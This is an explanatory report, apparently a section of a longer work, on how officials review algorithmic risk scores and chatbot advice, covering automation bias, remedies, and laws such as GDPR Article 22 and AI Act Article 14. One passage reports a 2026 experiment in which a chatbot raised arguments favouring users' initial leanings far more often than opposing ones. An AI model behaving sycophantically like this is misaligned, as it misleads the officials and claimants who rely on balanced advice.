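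In an American hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified white and nonwhite men. Researchers varied how obvious the AI's bias was: it recommended one candidate of each race, recommended only candidates of one race, or favoured a race about as much as real AI models do. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people's choices mirrored the AI's bias. Together with the European study, this suggests that adding a human reviewer is a weak protection against discriminatory software.

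### How lay people use risk scores

Most early experiments on risk scores used members of the public, because judges are few and busy. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 American online workers in June 2018 to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker judged 25 real defendants and earned more for accurate predictions. Only some workers saw a computed risk score.

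Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far it moved the average prediction:

influence = (average prediction with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

Participants who saw the risk score gave it more weight than their own judgement. Its average influence was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it say 42 percent, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

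Participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. Participants without a score predicted at least a 50 percent risk for 17.7 percent of the defendants who stayed out of trouble. The figure was 14.8 percent for participants with a score, and would have been 10.1 percent using the score alone. Participants could not tell how accurate the scores were, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the less accurate they were.

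When the score was higher than people's own estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Race made no difference when the score was lower. This is evidence that people accept unfavorable scores more readily for some groups, but the practical effect was small. High scores raised predicted risk by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

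A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. A judge deciding on release must weigh the danger of a new offence against the defendant's freedom, but the score measures only the danger. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that more accurate predictions may not improve decisions if they draw attention away from other goals. In a NeurIPS talk on their experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen reported that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. An official affected this way could override scores as often as before and still make harsher decisions.

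The participants in these experiments were not judges, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. A judge knows more, hears a lawyer argue for release, and may have to explain the decision in public. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which mistakes people are prone to make than of how often judges make them.

### Time, justification and blame

The way an office organises its work affects how likely officials are to defer. Even a conscientious official has time to override only so many results, as in the invented benefits office with 40 files a day. There is less experimental evidence on how time pressure affects the quality of attention. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, 37 percent failed a demanding check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. They were less accurate than the others, but not significantly so, which suggests that inattention alone didn't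 cause the errors.

Performance targets can leave officials too little time to judge a computed result for themselves. Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, while their bosses expected higher productivity. An official under that pressure has a good reason to approve a doubtful result. The survey is weak evidence that officials do so, because it covered workers in general and asked about workload rather than decisions.

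Many offices also require officials to give reasons for overriding a computed result but not for approving it. This makes disagreeing more work, but the amount of writing matters less than who reads it. Kentucky's judges and Catalan prison staff both had to justify overrides, but the judges made many and the prison staff very few. A judge can write a short reason and expect little trouble, whereas a prison employee or a Polish employment counsellor may have to worry about how a superior will react.

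Missing information has a more direct effect. Dutch benefit officials who didn't know why the model had flagged a family could not check the reason, however much time they had. But supplying the facts is not enough by itself. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right, and many still left a wrong grade closer to 5 than it should have been.

Fear of blame can lead officials to follow a score or to reject it. An official who follows the score can point to the office's own procedure if something goes wrong, which may explain why low scores made some Virginia judges more lenient. But an official who fears the software's critics more than its errors can reject good advice to avoid looking like a rubber stamp.

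Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that following the procedure may not protect the official. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they often had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

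One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Years of automation had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they made mistakes and lost control. Public accounts that focused on pilot error left out much of that history.

A public office can set up the same arrangement without intending to. It gives an official 40 files a day, each with a recommendation, and records the official's name on every decision. When a wrong refusal comes to light, the office can point out that a person reviewed it. This is a convincing account of who tends to get blamed, but it doesn't predict how officials behave. Some may check more carefully because they expect to be blamed. That helps only if the office gives them enough time and information to find the errors.

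### Ignoring good advice

The caseworkers with the best chatbots could have done much better by following them more often. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot got 65 percent right, compared with 22 percent for the control group. They got the other 35 percent wrong even though the right answer was on the screen. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag when the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate and improved little once the chatbot was above 90 percent.

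An office that buys a better model may therefore get less benefit than it paid for. A chatbot that a company built for these caseworkers answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, which is already in the range where the gains shrink. Many models have improved since, but staff benefit only if they can find out how good the new model is.

People may be especially quick to abandon software after they see it fail. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen cite research in which people tolerated errors by algorithms less than errors by other people. This is the reverse of automation bias, and both can occur in the same office. Staff may trust a new system too much until it makes a memorable mistake, then trust it too little.

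In many cases, algorithmic advice has had little effect on American judges. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending. When judges override scores unevenly, they can widen the gap between groups, as they did in some Virginia courts. Green and Chen also cite a study of Broward County, Florida, where judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

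Officials sometimes have good reason to override a tool. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Analysts with the algorithm's lists were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time, presumably because the managers knew things about their staff that the algorithm didn't use. The experiment also attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases. These left the analysts free to decide, and raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points.

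In the *Better Together?* experiment, which covered 4,681 cases, child-protection workers likewise used a risk tool without following it mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers evidently had some idea when to depart from the score. They could draw on what the caller had told them, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers had only a few lines about an imaginary client.

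### Which remedies have worked?

One remedy is to make officials record their own view before they see the computed result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it at once with a simple explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Busy staff may also type in a careless first answer to get to the recommendation.

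Having officials decide before they see the score solves only part of the problem. Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting risk scores for pretrial release and loans, and almost all improved accuracy. But people did not adjust their reliance to the score's accuracy in any version, and racial bias remained in all of them. Writing down an intuition might even strengthen it for officials who, like the Dutch police, already tend to accept whatever matches it. The record would still be useful to the office, because it would show how often officials changed their minds after seeing the software's result.

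An official who uses a chatbot should also avoid telling it that first view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 1,500 participants, found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. An official who types "I am inclined to refuse this claim, do you agree?" is likely to get more reasons for refusing than for paying. The participants were not officials, and the 30 tasks included choosing investments and sharing money, but the chatbot produced the one-sidedness, so officials could be affected too.

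The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *‘Just like I thought’*, they had no effect on how much Dutch police officers trusted the recommendations. Green and Chen cite earlier work in which varying the explanation didn't change people's accuracy, and people did no better with a simple model they could inspect than with one they couldn't. An explanation of a wrong score can sound as reasonable as an explanation of a right one, so unless it includes something the official can check, it mainly gives them another reason to agree with the score.

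Officials can check a computed recommendation against the passages it cites. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant developed with American court attorneys and judges for cases in which the defendant has not responded. Courts still have to confirm that the plaintiff met the legal requirements, and overwhelmed staff often miss errors in the papers. The assistant uses language models to assess each requirement and links its recommendation to passages in the file. It reduced errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent on the requirements that involved the most searching through documents.

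These are the best cases, not the average, and the comparison group had no assistant, so the improvement may come from the recommendations, the citations or both. It is still the most encouraging result for a language model in this kind of work, partly because the task is easy to check. A reader can confirm in seconds whether a document is in the file, whereas there is nothing to look up for a risk score for next year. The Home Office's asylum summaries lacked such citations in the pilot.

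Displays of uncertainty have the same limitation as explanations. Gosciak and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that confidence scores can improve trust without improving accuracy if people and the model make mistakes on the same cases. An official who sees "60 percent sure" has reason to look harder, but the case may be difficult for the official and the model for the same reason. Evidence that general warnings work is also limited, and they can make people distrust correct suggestions.

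Planted errors have so far been more useful for measuring the problem than for reducing it. Airport security staff already face them, because software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags. A public office could do something similar with proposed decisions, as long as it removed the false ones before they took effect. Suppose it plants 40 wrong proposals among its officials' files and they catch ten, or 25 percent. They also correct 20 real errors in the same period. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones, there were probably around 80 real errors, and 60 got through. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent, but even that range is far more informative than an override rate.

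## What does the law require of the human reviewer, and does it work?

Laws on automated decisions often require a person to take part, but they rarely require an agency to find out whether that person catches errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee these algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". None requires an agency to test how well people work with a tool before adopting it.

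### How the word "solely" encourages a human step

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits significant decisions by software alone unless an exception applies. Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar bans, while Brazil and Uganda allow such decisions but protect the people affected. These bans usually exempt decisions that another law authorises, which may be why South Africa's ban did not stop the 2022 grant regulations from treating many automated checks as final.

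Suppose the invented benefits office wants software to decide all 10,000 of its claims. If no official takes part, the office needs a law authorising this and must give claimants the required safeguards. If a clerk approves every result, the office can argue that these requirements no longer apply. At 20 seconds a claim, the approvals take about 56 hours, far less work than getting a law through parliament. The clerk's approval adds little beyond that legal argument, because 20 seconds is too short to compare a claim with its evidence.

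It is hard to know how often agencies add a reviewer for this reason, but courts have relied on the distinction. Austria's employment service won its lawsuit in 2025 because its advisers had the authority to override the computed category. The CJEU's credit score ruling limits the tactic, since a score can count as a decision even if someone else signs the refusal. Green points out that in criminal justice and child protection, a person typically makes the final decision already, so a ban on solely automated decisions does not cover many of the most disputed tools.

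### What regulators count as meaningful

In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities addressed cases like the clerk's 20 seconds. They said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator likewise advised that Article 22 still applies if a person merely "rubber-stamped" the decision.

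Green finds three conditions that recur in such documents. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the software, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the computed result. But no document gives a standard for judging whether a particular review meets these conditions. Polish employment counsellors had the authority to change a profile but little time to consider doing so, and the guidance does not make clear how much time would have been enough.

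Regulators have also warned that a process may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This warning is sensible when the software is poor, but strange when it is accurate. If software is right in 98 of every 100 cases, an official who overrides ten of them can correct at most two errors and will change at least eight correct results. An office that disagreed with such software more often to prove its independence would make worse decisions.

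### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring consumers' credit, assessing risks in policing and asylum, and helping judges apply the law. Article 14 obliges developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

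- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the office using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules are much more specific than the word "meaningful". If the software counted as high-risk AI, they would probably rule out an arrangement like Australia's for aged care, where assessors are not allowed to override the funding level.

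The Act would not cover many of the systems in public offices, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have been excluded for this reason. Article 14 also sets no rate at which reviewers must catch errors. It requires developers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the automated result.

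For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A single reviewer may not be enough. According to research that Green cites, police officers in London judged computed face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. If two reviewers each accepted 60 percent of wrong matches and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong match 36 percent of the time. The improvement would probably be smaller, because both reviewers look at the same pair of similar faces. The Act also lets EU or national law exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the second check where it would be disproportionate.

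### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to most high-risk uses in public offices from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| US federal memo on agencies' use of AI | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |

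Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the regulation came into force on 27 July and delayed the duties for uses such as benefits and policing by 16 months. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028.

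One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for developers to follow in complying. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. People who think the demands are reasonable could also regret the delay, because claimants must wait another year for a right to a competent reviewer.

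Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. The word "solely" matters here too, but it refers to the evidence, not to who decides.

The GDPR has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed signs that the member states had dropped this restructuring. In a May draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, restored the wording of a right. But the draft's explanatory text still allows a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract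 even when a person could have made it. That would matter more to lenders than to benefits offices, which usually rely on a statute.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which is due in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

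### The British and American rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. This puts into statute what the regulator had already advised. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

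At the same time, the Act now lets software make most significant decisions alone if the organisation informs the person affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, which affects decisions on many disability and sickness benefits. A British office therefore has less reason to pretend that a person reviews its decisions, because it can often automate them openly. It still has some reason, since the safeguards apply only when no person is meaningfully involved.

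American federal agencies follow a different kind of rule, a memo from the White House's budget office known as M-25-21. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Having a person oversee the system or sign off on its output does not by itself take it out of this class. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train and assess the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to make their systems meet these requirements or stop using any system that didn't.

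However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memo also does not bind state courts or counties, so it does not cover Wisconsin's bail commissioners or Allegheny County's hotline workers. An agency could also argue that a score is not a "principal basis" because it is only one of several factors, much as a German credit agency could argue that banks do not draw strongly on its scores.

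### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that the approach rests on an untested assumption. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they follow wrong results and override right ones. The "meaningful" conditions do not solve this, because American judges can already override results and often do so harmfully, explanations can increase trust in wrong results, and people rarely ignore a number once they have seen it.

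He also objects that an agency usually buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. The objection is powerful when the reviewer has only the information the software used, but weaker when the reviewer knows something else, for example from telephoning the claimant in hospital.

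Green also argues that requiring a human reviewer makes bad tools acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff have the final say. Austria's employment service described its algorithm as precise and objective, but also as a mere "second opinion". Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, who had investigated badly but had not chosen the system. The chief had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

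The *Loomis* judgment is Green's best example of how discretion makes a tool acceptable. Wisconsin's highest court had serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to use it because they could depart from the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, and a judge who may not let it change any has no reason to look at it. He overstates the contradiction, since the court let scores influence matters such as the conditions of probation. But he is right that letting judges depart from the score did not resolve the court's doubts about the tool's accuracy.

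The survey covers documents that existed by about 2021, and much of the evidence on behaviour comes from American risk scores and laboratory tasks. Later experiments have had more mixed results. The child-protection workers in *Better Together?* and the court staff whose assistant cited the file both did better with software than without it. These results do not justify a general assumption that human review works, but they show that an agency can sometimes demonstrate that it does.

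### Justifying the tool before using it

Green would make agencies justify a high-stakes tool before they adopt it, rather than remove the reviewers and let the software run alone. Agencies would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the tool is. Green counts facial recognition by police among these. They would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, judged by public tests and the seriousness of a mistake.

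| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool decides most or all cases | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

The agency would need evidence that any combination of people and software works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would use the tool. If the officials made better decisions with it, the agency could introduce it and keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

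The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must report on a new technology's purpose and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before approving or rejecting the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded.

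The proposal is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, because an agency that relies on its reviewers to correct errors should be able to show that they correct some. The experiments also need not be large or slow, since 125 caseworkers were enough to show that people could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

Its weak point is that no experiment can determine how much discretion a decision needs. Australia's health department thinks home-care funding should depend on a uniform formula, while many assessors think it calls for clinical judgement. Public approval would settle who chooses, but the choice may not favour claimants, because they are often few and unpopular. Experiments also won't show whether officials check less carefully after two years of routine work than they did in the test.

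The American memo requires testing and impact assessments in advance. From December 2027, the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must cover how they will organise human oversight. Neither the memo nor the Act makes adoption depend on proof that reviewers catch errors, or on a public vote.

### What a reviewer may be worth apart from average accuracy

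Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a reviewer, partly because average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and 100 are gravely wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of these but also wrongly override 0.5 percent of the other decisions, or about 500, so about 94 percent of their overrides are mistakes. Leaving aside staff costs, the review still does more good than harm if a grave error is more than about 17 times as bad as a wrong override. That may be the case if a wrong override delays a payment by a week, while a grave error leaves a family without income for a year.

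This argument depends on reviewers noticing the serious errors, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. Allegheny County's workers did notice wrong scores, probably because they had heard the caller's account. The clerk with 20 seconds per claim would probably catch few of the 100. An office that relies on this argument should therefore give reviewers information the software lacks and send them the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

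A second reason is that someone should answer for the decision. Claimants need a person who can explain a refusal and has the power to correct it. But as Elish warns, a junior official can end up blamed for failures they had little control over, and Green adds that this would be true even if reviewers were good at their work. The official can answer for how the office handled one claim, but a senior manager should answer for choosing the software and for giving reviewers 20 seconds to check its results.

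Respect for the claimant is harder to measure. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. On this view, a person who may lose a child or a home is owed a hearing by someone who can understand what they say, even if the hearing rarely changes the outcome.

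The argument is persuasive for decisions of that kind, but it does not justify requiring a person to sign every tax assessment. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green also cites, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Human decisions can also be disrespectful, as when the young women got smaller Dutch grants because they could sew. And a reviewer who has no time to listen gives the claimant only the appearance of a hearing, which may be worse than telling the claimant honestly that a computer decided.

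### Other safeguards, and whether they change outcomes

A written reason helps a claimant where an explanation on an official's screen often cannot, because the claimant knows facts the office does not. A builder who learns that a debt was calculated from assumed earnings of $750 a fortnight can see at once that the figure is wrong. But there is little direct evidence on how often reasons change results, and claimants can use them only if someone has the power to reconsider the decision.

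Appeals have the clearest effect on individual cases. In Australian aged care, the department changed its decision on appeal more often than it affirmed it. But most of the laws against solely automated decisions in Green's survey rely on people to ask for human intervention after the decision, and many will not know how or have the means. If 1,000 people receive wrong refusals, a tenth appeal and 60 percent of those win, 940 wrong refusals still stand. An office could do much better by treating successful appeals as evidence about the software. If the 60 winners all had income from a lodger, it could correct the rule on lodger income and reopen similar cases.

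The Netherlands and the UK have public registers of the systems that agencies use, and the AI Act will require public authorities to register their high-risk systems. An entry can show a lawyer or journalist what to ask about, but it doesn't correct any decision by itself, and there is little evidence that registers have changed outcomes. The Cambridge ordinance is stronger because publication comes before a vote that can stop the purchase.

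Audits can find errors that no claimant would spot, such as the Dutch insurance agency's failure to update its software after the law changed. Whether they lead to improvements depends on what the agency must do about the findings. Australia's aged care department merely "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to restore an override. Routine quality checks can also achieve very little. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, studied a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in which staff checked a random sample of draft decisions. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or a higher court overturned the result. People wrote those drafts, but the finding suggests that adding a second reader may not improve algorithmic decisions either.

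Courts have more power to change a rule for everyone it affects. From 2016, Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. Some sued, and the case revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2018 a state court barred Arkansas from using the system because the state had not properly notified the public before introducing it. The case supports Green's proposal for public comment, since people with cerebral palsy might have raised the problem before anyone lost care. It also shows that the main drawback of court review is delay, since people had lived with reduced care for about two years before the ruling.

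A power to suspend a system can prevent that delay. Austria's data protection authority stopped the employment service's algorithm before its national launch. But an authority that acts early may be mistaken, and a court later found the Austrian system lawful, too late to save the project. In the Robodebt case, the government made the opposite mistake by waiting too long to act.

The AI Act will oblige an office to suspend a high-risk system if the office has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a serious risk to people's safety or rights. That duty is practical only if the office has another way to decide. A court can go back to holding bail hearings without a risk score. The Dutch tax administration, which decides about ten million returns a year by computer, would need either an older version of the software or thousands of officials it no longer employs.
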